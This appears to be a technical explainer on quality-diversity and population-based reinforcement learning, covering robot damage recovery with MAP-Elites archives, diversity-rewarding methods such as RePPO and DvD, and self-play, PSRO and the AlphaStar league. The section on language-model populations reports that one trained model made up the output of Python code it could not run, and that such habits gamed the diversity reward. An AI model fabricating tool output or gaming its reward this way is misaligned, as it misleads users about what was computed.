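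A policy with a million four-byte weights takes up 4 MB, so a full grid of 10,000 cells needs 40 GB. A fifth descriptor with ten bins would raise that to 400 GB. A language model with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 GB, so 10,000 of them would need 140 TB.

Testing solutions can require more resources than storing them. The archive in the robot experiment described next had 15,625 cells and took 40 million simulated walks, about 2,560 per cell. At five seconds each, that is more than six years of simulated walking, which took a 16-core computer about two weeks. If each new solution had needed ten tests to average out noise, the experiment would have taken about twenty weeks.

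Hedayatian and colleagues cite these drawbacks as a reason not to use cells when policies are large. Their method, RePPO, trains a small population of policies directly and rewards them for behaving differently.

### A robot with a missing leg

The best-known use of an archive is damage recovery. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues built archives of gaits for a six-legged robot with 18 motors. The descriptor was the share of time each leg touched the ground, divided into five bins per leg, and fitness was the distance covered in five seconds. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of the 15,625 cells using only a simulation of the undamaged robot.

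They then damaged the real robot. It did not diagnose the fault, but searched the archive for a gait that still worked:

1. The program starts with the simulated speed of every stored gait as its prediction.
2. It picks the gait with the highest predicted speed, plus a small bonus for uncertainty.
3. The robot tries that gait for five seconds and measures its speed.
4. The program corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones.
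5. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the best remaining prediction.

The size of each correction depends on the distance *d* between two gaits' descriptors. After one test, the program multiplies the error by roughly

*k*(*d*) = (1 + √5*d*/ρ + 5*d*²/(3ρ²)) · exp(−√5*d*/ρ)

where ρ, now a length setting and not novelty, is 0.4. Suppose the program expects 0.40 meters per second and the robot manages 0.10, an error of 0.30. For a gait that differs by one bin on one leg, *d* is 0.25 and *k* is about 0.75, so its prediction falls by 0.23. For a gait that keeps one leg in the air where the first kept it on the ground, *d* is 1 and *k* is about 0.06, so its prediction falls by only 0.02. One failed trial therefore rules out a whole family of similar gaits and sends the robot to a different one.

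The researchers ran 40 trials of the whole procedure in each of six conditions. The table gives median speeds in meters per second, next to those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
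| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of 8 tries and 66 seconds. In 90% of cases it took between 3 and 16 tries.

### Why the stored gaits helped

Cully and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each reduced version in simulation, taking off each of the robot's six legs in turn. The table shows the median speed of the best gait found, in meters per second.

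| Method | After 17 tries | After 150 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the archive | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Same search of the archive, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gradient search within the archive | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Model-based search without an archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gradient search without an archive | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit came from the archive. Even random picks from it did far better than a sophisticated search of the robot's 36 control parameters, because two weeks of simulation had already discarded nearly all the settings that don't make it walk.

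But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of quality. The stored gaits are both varied and fast, and the researchers did not test an archive of 13,000 fast but similar gaits. The best evidence that variety mattered is how the predictions changed when the robot lost a leg. Most of the gaits that had looked promising failed, but good ones remained among those that hardly used that leg. A collection of similar gaits that all depended on that leg would have contained no good alternative.

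Results stayed much the same when the researchers drew six descriptors at random from a list of 63, which included energy use, body tilt and the angle of each leg. But all of these describe how the robot moves, so the finding doesn't show that any descriptor would work.

### When stored behavior fails

An archive can't help if none of its behaviors works after the change. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin with each of 14 faults. The arm succeeded in all 15 runs for each of 12 faults, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. The postures that would have worked were not in the archive. The archive's descriptor was the final position of the gripper, so it kept only one way of reaching each position, the one that bent the joints most evenly.

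The six-legged robot's ability to adapt to changes in its environment is also limited. In simulations with one leg missing, the robot found gaits faster than 0.2 meters per second within 15 tries on slopes of up to 10 degrees. On steeper slopes, it needed more tries and did worse, probably because its simple controller couldn't adjust the legs to the slope.

Stored solutions may also fail to reproduce their recorded scores. A gait that works in a simulator may work less well on a real robot, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. The six-legged robot needed a median of three tries even when it was undamaged. It would have stopped after one if the first gait it tried had been as fast as the archive predicted.

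Measurement noise inflates the recorded scores, because MAP-Elites keeps the highest score it has measured in each cell. Suppose it tests 100 equally fast gaits that belong in the same cell, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 meters per second. The recorded speed of the gait it keeps will be about 0.125 meters per second too high on average. A new gait that is truly 0.1 meters per second faster will then be rejected about two times in three if the program tests it only once.

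This produces the "illusory" archives described earlier. Qin and colleagues note that most QD methods still assume that repeating a test gives the same result. Retesting occupants and using their average score instead of their best reduces the problem but requires more tests.

Cully and colleagues' search handles wrong predictions by measuring the robot's real speed, but it treats each trial as a separate experiment, so the robot has to return to its starting point between trials. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) removed this requirement in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*. They generated hundreds of behaviors with a simulator of the intact robot, then let the damaged robot learn while it continued its task. Without human help, robots recovered most of their ability to move among obstacles.

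### When an archive provably helps

For some problems, keeping inferior solutions provably speeds up the search. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* compares MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that selects only for fitness. One class of problems involves choosing a limited number of items whose combined value has diminishing returns. MAP-Elites reaches the best approximation that an algorithm can guarantee in polynomial time, while the fitness-only algorithm needs exponential time to do so on some instances.

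Suppose a developer wants to place *k* sensors at *n* possible sites to cover as much of a building as possible. The archive has one cell for each number of sensors from 0 to *k*, and starts with the empty selection. Let OPT be the largest area that *k* sensors can cover, and *fᵢ* the area covered by the stored selection of *i* sensors.

Adding all *k* sites of the best selection would raise coverage to at least OPT, so one of those sites must add at least (OPT − *fᵢ*)/*k* on its own. The program picks the right cell with probability at least 1/(*k* + 1), and adds exactly that site with probability at least 1/(e*n*). Each time this happens, the next cell's shortfall is at most (1 − 1/*k*) times the current one. After *k* such steps,

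OPT − *fₖ* ≤ (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* · OPT ≤ OPT/e

The archive therefore ends up with a selection that covers at least 63% of the area covered by the best possible selection. On average this takes at most e*nk*(*k* + 1) tests, or about 30,000 for 10 sensors and 100 sites. The archive reaches this selection by building on smaller ones. A search that keeps only the highest scorer discards those smaller selections, and can get stuck on a full selection that can be improved only by moving several sensors at once.

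The proof works because the cells form a path of easy steps. The same is true on TwoMax, whose peaks are all zeros and all ones, if there is one cell for each number of ones. MAP-Elites can then fill the cells one after another in both directions, and with 100-bit strings it finds both peaks within 250,000 tests on average.

A poor descriptor removes this advantage. If the descriptor on TwoMax is only the first two bits, the archive has four cells. If one lineage reaches all zeros early, its descendants can fill the other three cells with strings that are zero everywhere after the first two bits. These score at least 98 out of 100 and displace any string still climbing toward all ones. The archive then has full coverage, but all its solutions lie on or next to the same peak, and escaping would require flipping nearly every bit at once.

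### Archives of teams

Recent work applies the same approach to teams of agents that learn together. In *Quality-Diversity for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) store a whole team's policies in each cell. They tested their method, MIQD, on simulated bodies in which different agents control different joints.

The main concern behind MIQD is that a descriptor averaged over a whole episode hides changes within it. A two-legged body might hop on its left leg for the first half of an episode and on its right leg for the second, while another might switch legs at every step. In both cases each foot touches the ground half the time, so the two movements have the same descriptor. MIQD instead computes descriptors over short windows, which would show left-leg hopping in one half and right-leg hopping in the other.

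The program uses these short-term descriptors to train its critic. It adds to the task reward a reward based on mutual information, which measures how strongly a team's actions in a given state are associated with the target behavior. Each agent can then learn which of its actions contribute to the behavior, which it couldn't learn from a single comparison at the end of the episode.

Chen and colleagues report that MIQD consistently outperformed strong alternatives on maximum fitness, coverage and QD-score. They also argue that teams without diversity cope worse with new or disturbed environments, but none of these measures tests that claim.

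## Rewarding agents for behaving differently from each other

When policies are too large to store in an archive, a developer can train a small population with gradient updates and include behavioral difference in the objective. The simplest version adds a bonus to each agent's reward equal to a weight λ times the agent's average behavioral distance from the others. Lineages can't disappear because agents don't copy each other.

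The average distance is a poor target because, as shown earlier, two pairs of clones can have a larger average distance than four different agents. Rewarding it can also make a population cycle through behaviors, because each agent moves away from the others, which then move too. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) reports this cycling in a method with such a bonus. The method often did well at first and then abandoned successful behavior for something new.

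### Diversity as a volume

Their own method, DvD (Diversity via Determinants), describes each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states. It then puts the similarities between policies into a matrix K, as the Vendi score does. *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the objective as

(1 − λ) Σ J(πᵢ) + λ det(K)

where J(πᵢ) is the expected reward of policy *i*. The determinant det(K) measures the volume that the policies span in behavior space. It is 1 if no two policies have anything in common and 0 if any two are identical. Two pairs of clones therefore score 0 however far apart the pairs are.

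The determinant shrinks quickly as the population grows. If every pair of agents has similarity 0.5, the determinant is 0.19 for 5 agents but less than 10⁻⁸ for 32. Parker-Holder and colleagues used populations of three to five agents.

DvD also adjusts λ during training. Before each update, a bandit algorithm chooses between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5. It learns from experience which option succeeds most often, and a choice counts as a success if the reward then rises. In a task where a wall blocked the direct route to the goal, DvD got around the wall in all ten runs, while a search without a diversity term and one with the average-distance bonus both failed. On a simulated humanoid, where an agent that stands still scores 5000, the best of five DvD agents reached a median score of 6091, compared with 5654 for five agents trained without the diversity term.

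This is good evidence that the diversity term helps exploration, but the term doesn't guarantee a varied final population. The bandit adjusts it based only on whether the reward improves, so it can be switched off. That may be why DvD's ten policies behaved almost identically in the AutoQD comparison described earlier.

### Bonuses only for agents that are already good

SMERL pays for difference only when an agent performs well. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained one network that behaves as five policies, depending on which of five labels it receives. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states a policy visits and guesses its label *z*. The bonus at state *s* is

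log *q*(*z*|*s*) − log *p*(*z*)

where *q* is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and *p* is 1/5. A policy that is impossible to tell apart from the others earns 0, and one that the discriminator always recognizes earns log 5, or about 1.6. The program pays this bonus only if the policy's total reward is within a margin ε of what an ordinary agent achieved in an earlier training run. Kumar and colleagues set ε to 10% of that agent's reward.

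The tests then added obstacles, pushed on a joint or disabled motors. SMERL tried each of its five policies once and kept the best. In every type of test, it was at least as robust as five policies trained without the diversity bonus, over three random seeds.

In one run on HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, having several policies to choose from helped under some disturbances but not others. Policy 5 was best without disturbance, but policy 1 was best under a force of 300 and policy 3 under a force of 500. At a force of 900, all five did badly. With obstacles, policy 5 was best at every height, so the alternatives added nothing. Kumar and colleagues expect SMERL to help only if a policy that suits the new conditions was already nearly optimal in the old ones.

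The discriminator can tell policies apart by any detectable difference, even one as trivial as a slightly different posture. Once it identifies every policy with certainty, making the policies more different doesn't increase the bonus.

DOMiNO also requires agents to perform well, but it sets the required reward during training. According to *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), DOMiNO's first policy pursues only the task reward, and every other policy must earn at least a fraction α of the first one's average reward. If a policy falls below that level, the program shifts weight from diversity to the task, and if the policy rises above it, the program shifts weight back. With α = 0.9 and a first policy that averages 100, the others can diversify as long as they average at least 90.

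The diversity reward pushes policies apart when they are close and pulls them together when they are far apart, so a developer can also choose how far apart they should settle. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), this distance and α controlled diversity and quality largely separately on simulated walking tasks, and lowering α allowed more diversity. Setting α means deciding how much performance to give up, which is usually easier than guessing a value for λ.

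### Training only the winner

Poppy has no diversity term at all. Grinsztajn, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2022), in *Winner Takes It All*, designed it for planning problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities, where a user can run every agent and keep the best answer. It maximizes the expected score of the best agent on each problem, and the gradient of that objective is

(R₁ − R₂) ∇ log *p*(τ₁)

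averaged over problems. R₁ and R₂ are the best and second-best scores, and *p*(τ₁) is the probability that the winning agent gives to its own solution. Only the winner learns from a problem, in proportion to how much the population would lose without it.

The paper illustrates this with a maze. Going up always earns 2 scoops of ice cream. The left and right paths average 1.5 scoops. One earns more than 2 and the other earns less, but an agent can't tell which is which. A single agent should go up. Two agents do better if one always goes left and the other always goes right, because although each averages only 1.5 scoops, one of them always finds the larger prize.

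Poppy starts with one ordinary agent and clones it, and the clones then diverge as they win different problems. Starting from random agents was less stable, because one agent could win nearly everything at first and then be the only one to learn. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that even with clones, the objective doesn't strictly guarantee diversity, because if one agent were best on every problem, the others would never improve. But in their tests, Poppy outperformed the other reinforcement-learning methods on all four types of problem, and it needed no behavior descriptor.

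### The objective behind RePPO

RePPO, which Hedayatian and colleagues published in October 2026, goes back to explicit descriptors. Its objective comes from *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, which treats each agent as a lamp in behavior space. The lamp's brightness is the agent's quality, and its light fades with distance. The value at each point is the light from whichever lamp is brightest there, and a population's score is the total over the whole space. That total is hard to compute, so the method maximizes a lower bound:

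S = Σ *fᵢ* − Σ √(*fᵢfⱼ*) exp(−*dᵢⱼ*²/ℓ²)

The first sum adds up the agents' qualities *f*. The second subtracts a penalty for overlap between each pair of agents, where *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between their descriptors and the bandwidth ℓ sets how far the penalty reaches.

If two agents of quality 1 behave identically, *d* is 0, the penalty is 1 and S = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the duplicate adds nothing. If they are far apart, the penalty is nearly 0 and S is nearly 2, so the second agent adds nearly its full quality. When *d* equals ℓ, S is about 1.63.

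The penalty is smaller for pairs of low-quality agents. Two identical agents of quality 0.1 lose only a combined 0.1, so early in training most of the selection pressure is toward learning the task.

### Turning the objective into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, but S describes a whole population. Hedayatian and colleagues connect the two for descriptors that add up over time, such as the share of time a foot touches the ground. At each step, the signal for that foot is +1 on the ground and −1 in the air. If *r* is the task reward and **m** is the list of such signals, then following the gradient of S for agent *k* amounts to training it on the reward

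*W*ₖ *r* + **c**ₖ · **m**

The vector **c**ₖ points away from similar agents:

**c**ₖ = Σ (2√(*fₖfᵢ*)/ℓ²) exp(−*dₖᵢ*²/ℓ²) (**b**ₖ − **b**ᵢ)

where **b**ₖ is agent *k*'s descriptor. If agent *k* keeps its left foot on the ground slightly more than its neighbors do, the reward pays it to do so even more.

The push is strongest when two agents are about 0.7ℓ apart and fades beyond that. It disappears when they coincide exactly, because **b**ₖ − **b**ᵢ is then zero and gives no direction in which to separate them. Exact clones would therefore stay together if the program measured their behavior perfectly. In practice, randomness in training and measurement gives them slightly different descriptors, and the push can increase that difference.

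The other coefficient, *W*ₖ, caused more trouble:

*W*ₖ = 1 − ½ Σ √(*fᵢ*/*fₖ*) exp(−*dₖᵢ*²/ℓ²)

With four identical agents of quality 1, *W*ₖ is 1 − 3/2 = −½, so the reward encourages each agent to do worse at the task. If one agent's quality drops to 0.81, the objective S rises from 4 − 6 = −2 to −1.89. Four identical agents should be worth as much as one, but the lower bound subtracts too much because it counts an overlap for each of the six pairs.

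Crowding like this is common early in training. When Hedayatian and colleagues used the exact coefficient on Humanoid, training collapsed in all three runs. The best policy scored 282 on average, compared with 8336 when they fixed *W*ₖ at 1. RePPO therefore always gives the task reward full weight, although this means it no longer follows the gradient of S exactly.

Each training round then works as follows:

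1. Every policy collects experience, and the program updates running averages of its score and descriptor.
2. The program computes each policy's push away from its nearest neighbors in behavior space, usually eight of them.
3. It shortens any push that exceeds a fixed cap.
4. Each policy trains with PPO on the task and behavior signals together, with the push setting the weights of the behavior signals.

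### Results on robots and Atari games

Hedayatian and colleagues trained 32 policies with RePPO and 32 independent policies with the same compute on four simulated robots. The descriptor was how often each foot touched the ground. The table also includes DCRL-ME, the archive method that came closest to RePPO overall. The researchers first discarded policies that scored below 10% of the best score found on the task, or below 25% on Ant. All figures are averages over random seeds.

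| Task | Best score: RePPO | Independent | DCRL-ME | Mean score: RePPO | Independent | DCRL-ME | Vendi score: RePPO | Independent | DCRL-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4090 | 4339 | 1335 | 3011 | 3683 | 1174 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 2.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 9536 | 10185 | 7449 | 4419 | 9125 | 4471 | 6.02 | 1.04 | 5.55 |
| Humanoid | 8190 | 8601 | 7594 | 6130 | 6744 | 4263 | 6.38 | 1.28 | 3.27 |
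| Walker2D | 7764 | 7624 | 6512 | 4035 | 6191 | 3214 | 4.59 | 1.15 | 5.21 |

The independent policies converged on nearly the same gait even though they never exchanged anything, so gentler selection would not have made them more diverse. RePPO's best policies scored within about 6% of the best independent ones or slightly higher, but the added variety lowered the average score, which fell by half on HalfCheetah.

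RePPO had the highest product of mean score and Vendi score on all four tasks, but the ranking on Ant depends on the filter. Without the filter, DCRL-ME's archive was far more diverse, mostly because it held robots that stood nearly still with different legs in the air. The Vendi scores also use the same foot contacts that RePPO rewards, so they don't measure whether the policies differ in any other way.

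In all four Atari games tested, eight policies trained with RePPO were more varied than eight trained independently, with similar or better mean scores. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, every independent policy patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some policies into shallower water, and in four of five runs its best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independent policy. The best score averaged 3382 with RePPO and 1907 with independent training.

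In this game, rewarding diversity led to a better strategy. But depth was one of the two descriptors the researchers had chosen for the game, and RePPO might not have found the strategy if they had chosen, say, the submarine's speed instead. In the other three games, the best scores were about the same with and without RePPO.

### Populations of language models

Hedayatian and colleagues also trained populations of five language models on math problems, starting from Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B. Each population shared one frozen base model, and each member trained its own small set of additional weights. Four descriptors measured how much a correct solution used Python code, explicit checking, mathematical notation, and lists or headings. Wrong solutions counted as neutral, so a member couldn't become distinctive by writing wrong answers in an unusual style.

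| Base model | Training | Accuracy per member | Vendi score | Author identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Independent | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3 | RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite | Independent | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite | RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified which of the five members wrote a solution. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. RePPO made the members much easier to tell apart and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Prompting the untrained base model for different styles had much less effect, with Vendi scores of at most 1.11, and lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points.

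But the members differed mostly in presentation, not in strategy. On a problem about seating two boys next to each other, all five members treated the boys as one block and multiplied the same two numbers. Variety also didn't help either population solve more problems. With 40 attempts per problem, eight from each member, the Qwen3 population solved 71.5% with RePPO and 71.3% without it, and the Granite population solved 79.1% with it and 79.3% without it.

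Some of the new habits were undesirable. One Qwen3 member included Python in 92% of its solutions, nearly always after it had already solved the problem in prose. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, which matched what the code would print only half the time. One Granite member sometimes repeated the same check several times. Both habits earned the diversity reward because the descriptors measured the amount of code and checking, not whether it was useful.

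### Setting the strength of the diversity term

The independent runs recommended earlier for monitoring are also the starting point for setting the strength of the diversity reward, because the right strength depends on how varied those agents already are and how well they score. If the developer has a clear limit on how much performance they can give up, a constraint like DOMiNO's is the easiest choice. The size of the limit still matters. Kumar and colleagues found that SMERL's robustness was sensitive to this limit (ε), and that 10% worked better than 20% or 30%.

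RePPO has two main settings. The cap limits how strongly difference can affect an update, and the bandwidth ℓ determines how close two policies must be to repel each other. The defaults are a cap of 1 and ℓ² = 0.1. Hedayatian and colleagues varied the two settings one at a time on Humanoid, with three runs each.

| Setting | Mean score | Best score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 6200 | 8336 | 6.33 |
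| Cap 0.1 | 6093 | 8553 | 3.92 |
| Cap 8 | 4691 | 6817 | 6.70 |
| ℓ² = 0.02 | 6703 | 9031 | 4.80 |
| ℓ² = 0.5 | 5348 | 7407 | 6.84 |
| ℓ² = 5 | 5272 | 7177 | 6.35 |

Raising the cap from 0.1 to 1 made the population much more diverse with almost no loss in score. Raising it to 8 added little diversity and lowered the mean score by a quarter. It therefore makes sense to start with a weak term and strengthen it until diversity levels off or the best agent's score starts to fall. The bandwidth ℓ should roughly match the spacing the developer wants, because policies much closer or much farther apart than 0.7ℓ hardly repel each other.

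The term is too weak if the population's Vendi score stays close to that of the independent runs. The same problem can be easier to see in team tasks. In Bettini and colleagues' soccer simulation, when all the players on a team shared one policy, they often all chased the ball.

A falling mean score alone doesn't show that the term is too strong, since unusual behaviors are often slower. The clearer signs are:

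- The best agent falls well below the best independent one.
- Fitness keeps dropping while diversity no longer rises.
- Agents learn a good behavior and then abandon it.
- Policies gather at the extremes of the descriptors and leave the middle empty, as happened on Humanoid when the bandwidth was too large.

Bettini and colleagues set the amount of diversity directly, so they don't have to choose a weight for it. Each player's policy is a shared part plus an individual deviation, and the program multiplies the deviations by the target diversity divided by the current diversity. Without a target, players in five-a-side games with kicking became extremely different from each other and failed to learn the task. Finding the right target still takes trial and error. In two-a-side games, letting the players kick raised the best target from 0.2 to 0.75.

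None of these adjustments can fix a descriptor that measures the wrong thing. A developer can check for this by measuring a kind of diversity that the reward ignores, such as variety in the methods models use to solve a problem. If diversity increases only in the rewarded descriptors, the developer should change them, because a larger diversity reward would mostly exaggerate the same superficial differences.

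## Competitive self-play: cycles, leagues and exploitable agents

In competitive games, a developer can test a population's diversity without a behavior descriptor by training a new opponent against the finished population and seeing how badly the population loses. Agents trained by self-play often do poorly on this test because they have only learned to beat opponents from their own training run.

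### How self-play goes in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version only against the one before it. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 learns to play paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Version 4 is identical to version 1, even though each new version looked like progress because it won every game against the previous one.

This happens because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. In a transitive game, an agent that beats the current champion also beats everyone the champion beats, so training against the latest version is enough.

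Non-transitivity also makes win rates in self-play misleading, because the opponents are mostly earlier versions of the agent. An agent that always plays paper wins every game against a population of rock players but loses every game to an outside opponent that plays scissors.

### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could gain. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, define it for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

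E(π) = ½ Σᵢ [max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

Here π is a pair of strategies and uᵢ(π) is player *i*'s expected payoff. The maximum covers every strategy πᵢ′ that player *i* could switch to while the other player keeps π₋ᵢ. Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Two players who always choose rock draw every game, and either could gain 1 by switching to paper, so exploitability is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If both players choose each move a third of the time, neither can improve on an average payoff of 0 by switching, so exploitability is 0.

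Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of a population's members can achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of rock players scores 1, whether it has one member or a hundred. Adding a paper player lowers the score to ⅓, which the best mixture achieves by playing paper two-thirds of the time. Adding a scissors player lowers it to 0. Unlike coverage or the Vendi score, this measure counts only differences that help against an opponent.

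Nobody can compute the best possible opponent for an agent in a large game, so researchers train an attacker to approximate it. The attacker's results give only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, because the attacker may miss weaknesses that exist.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play prevents the simple cycle by training each new version against an equal mixture of all earlier versions. The table shows this process in rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock. When two replies are equally good, the new version plays the one its predecessor didn't play.

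| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the mixture | Next version plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Paper |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 | Rock |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1/10 | Paper |

The mixture approaches equilibrium, as it does in any two-player zero-sum game if each reply is a best response. But version 10 on its own always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1. A developer who keeps only the newest version loses the mixture's protection against exploitation, unless that version has learned to vary its play.

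Fictitious play is also wasteful in large games, because most training matches are against old versions that the learner already beats almost every time.

### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture of opponents more carefully. The method repeats four steps:

1. The program plays the members of the two players' populations against each other and records the average payoffs in a table.
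2. It treats the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of member, and computes a Nash equilibrium of that game.
3. For each player, it uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. It adds the new policies to the populations and returns to step 1.

At the end, the developer keeps the equilibrium mixture, not a single policy.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO starts with rock and adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so PSRO adds scissors next. With all three moves in the population, the equilibrium is an even mixture and the search ends.

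After paper joins, the equilibrium mixture is pure paper, which still has an exploitability of 1, although population exploitability has fallen to ⅓. Yao and colleagues therefore prefer population exploitability for tracking progress. In a finite game, it never rises as PSRO adds members, and it reaches zero after finitely many steps if every reply is an exact best response.

The number of steps can be very large, however. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any rule that chooses the mixture using only payoffs within the population, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every possible strategy first. The payoff table contains no information about strategies outside the population, so a new member may beat the current mixture without making the population much harder to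 exploit.

### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents with different jobs. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe twelve learners, which trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen copies for others to play against. There were three kinds of learner:

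- **Main agents** (three, one for each of the game's races) are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% are against past main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** (three) look for weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games also practices on older main agents.
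- **League exploiters** (six) play against all past players and look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the program stores a frozen copy and resets the exploiter to a starting policy learned from human games, so it can look for a different weakness. League exploiters have a 25% chance of a reset when the program stores a copy. An exploiter doesn't have to be good at the game in general, because its purpose is to make the main agents fix a specific weakness.

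Matchmaking favors hard opponents. If learner A beats opponent B with probability *x*, the program picks B with a probability proportional to

*f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*

where a larger *p* concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. With *p* = 2 and win rates of 90%, 50% and 20% against three opponents, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The learner then plays 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them. Exploiters and struggling main agents can instead use *x*(1 − *x*), which favors opponents at about their own level and here gives 18%, 50% and 32%.

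This matters most for rare counter-strategies. Suppose an agent always beats 99 past players and always loses to one. Under fictitious play, it meets that player in only 1% of games, so it can win 99% overall without learning to beat it. Under the rule for hard opponents, it plays all of its games against that player.

The league was highly non-transitive. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. They counted a cycle only if each player beat the next in at least 70% of games.

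### What the league's ablations found

Vinyals and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of their system to find out what each contributed. They used one map, one race and a shorter training period. The Elo ratings below measure playing strength against a fixed set of test agents. Relative population performance compares whole leagues when each side chooses its best mixture of players.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
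|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

A separate experiment used only main agents and varied their opponents. The last column is the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1143 | 69% |
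| Past versions, favoring hard ones | 1273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half hard past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play achieved almost as high an Elo rating as the best combination, but its agents could no longer beat some of their own earlier versions, and the rating barely reflected this.

Human games also contributed variety. An agent trained without them reached 149 Elo, and one that started from a policy imitating people reached 1020. A penalty for drifting away from human play raised this to 1400, and rewards for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1540. Together these two changes added 520 points, while the exploiters added 284, although the penalty may also have helped by preserving skill. Developers without a large collection of human games can't copy this part of the method.

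The ablations are weaker evidence about resistance to unfamiliar opponents. Some of the test agents followed 17 strategies that the researchers had set aside, but 40 others were main agents and league exploiters from a full league run. Leagues with exploiters were therefore tested partly against the kind of opponent they had trained against. The experiment also has no league with extra main agents in place of the exploiters, so it can't separate the benefit of specialized roles from the benefit of more learners.

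AlphaStar's final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players in anonymous online matches. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches don't directly measure whether someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The main agents later proved fragile against some uncommon counter-strategies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* addresses this by giving each exploiter a specific goal, which made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses. The method also trains agents to adapt to the opponent's play, and it used orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaStar.

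### Adding a diversity term to PSRO

Exploiters create variety through their choice of opponents. Other methods keep PSRO's four steps but reward each new policy for being different as well as for winning. Yao and colleagues compare several such rewards:

| Diversity term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Effective diversity | Wins among the members used in the current equilibrium, ignoring losses |
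| Determinantal point process | Patterns of wins and losses that differ between members |
| Response diversity | Payoffs that no mixture of existing members produces |
| Behavioral diversity | States and actions that differ from those of the current equilibrium mixture |
| Policy space diversity | Choices of action that no mixture of existing members produces |

A determinantal point process is a way of drawing random subsets that favors dissimilar members. The diversity term is the expected size of such a subset:

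Σ λᵢ/(1 + λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ and M is the payoff table. Suppose the opponents are two fixed policies. If two members both beat the first and lose to the second, their payoffs are (1, −1) and (1, −1), and the score is 0.8. Replacing one of them with a policy that beats both opponents gives payoffs of (1, 1) and raises the score to 1.33. Replacing it with a policy that *loses* to both also gives 1.33.

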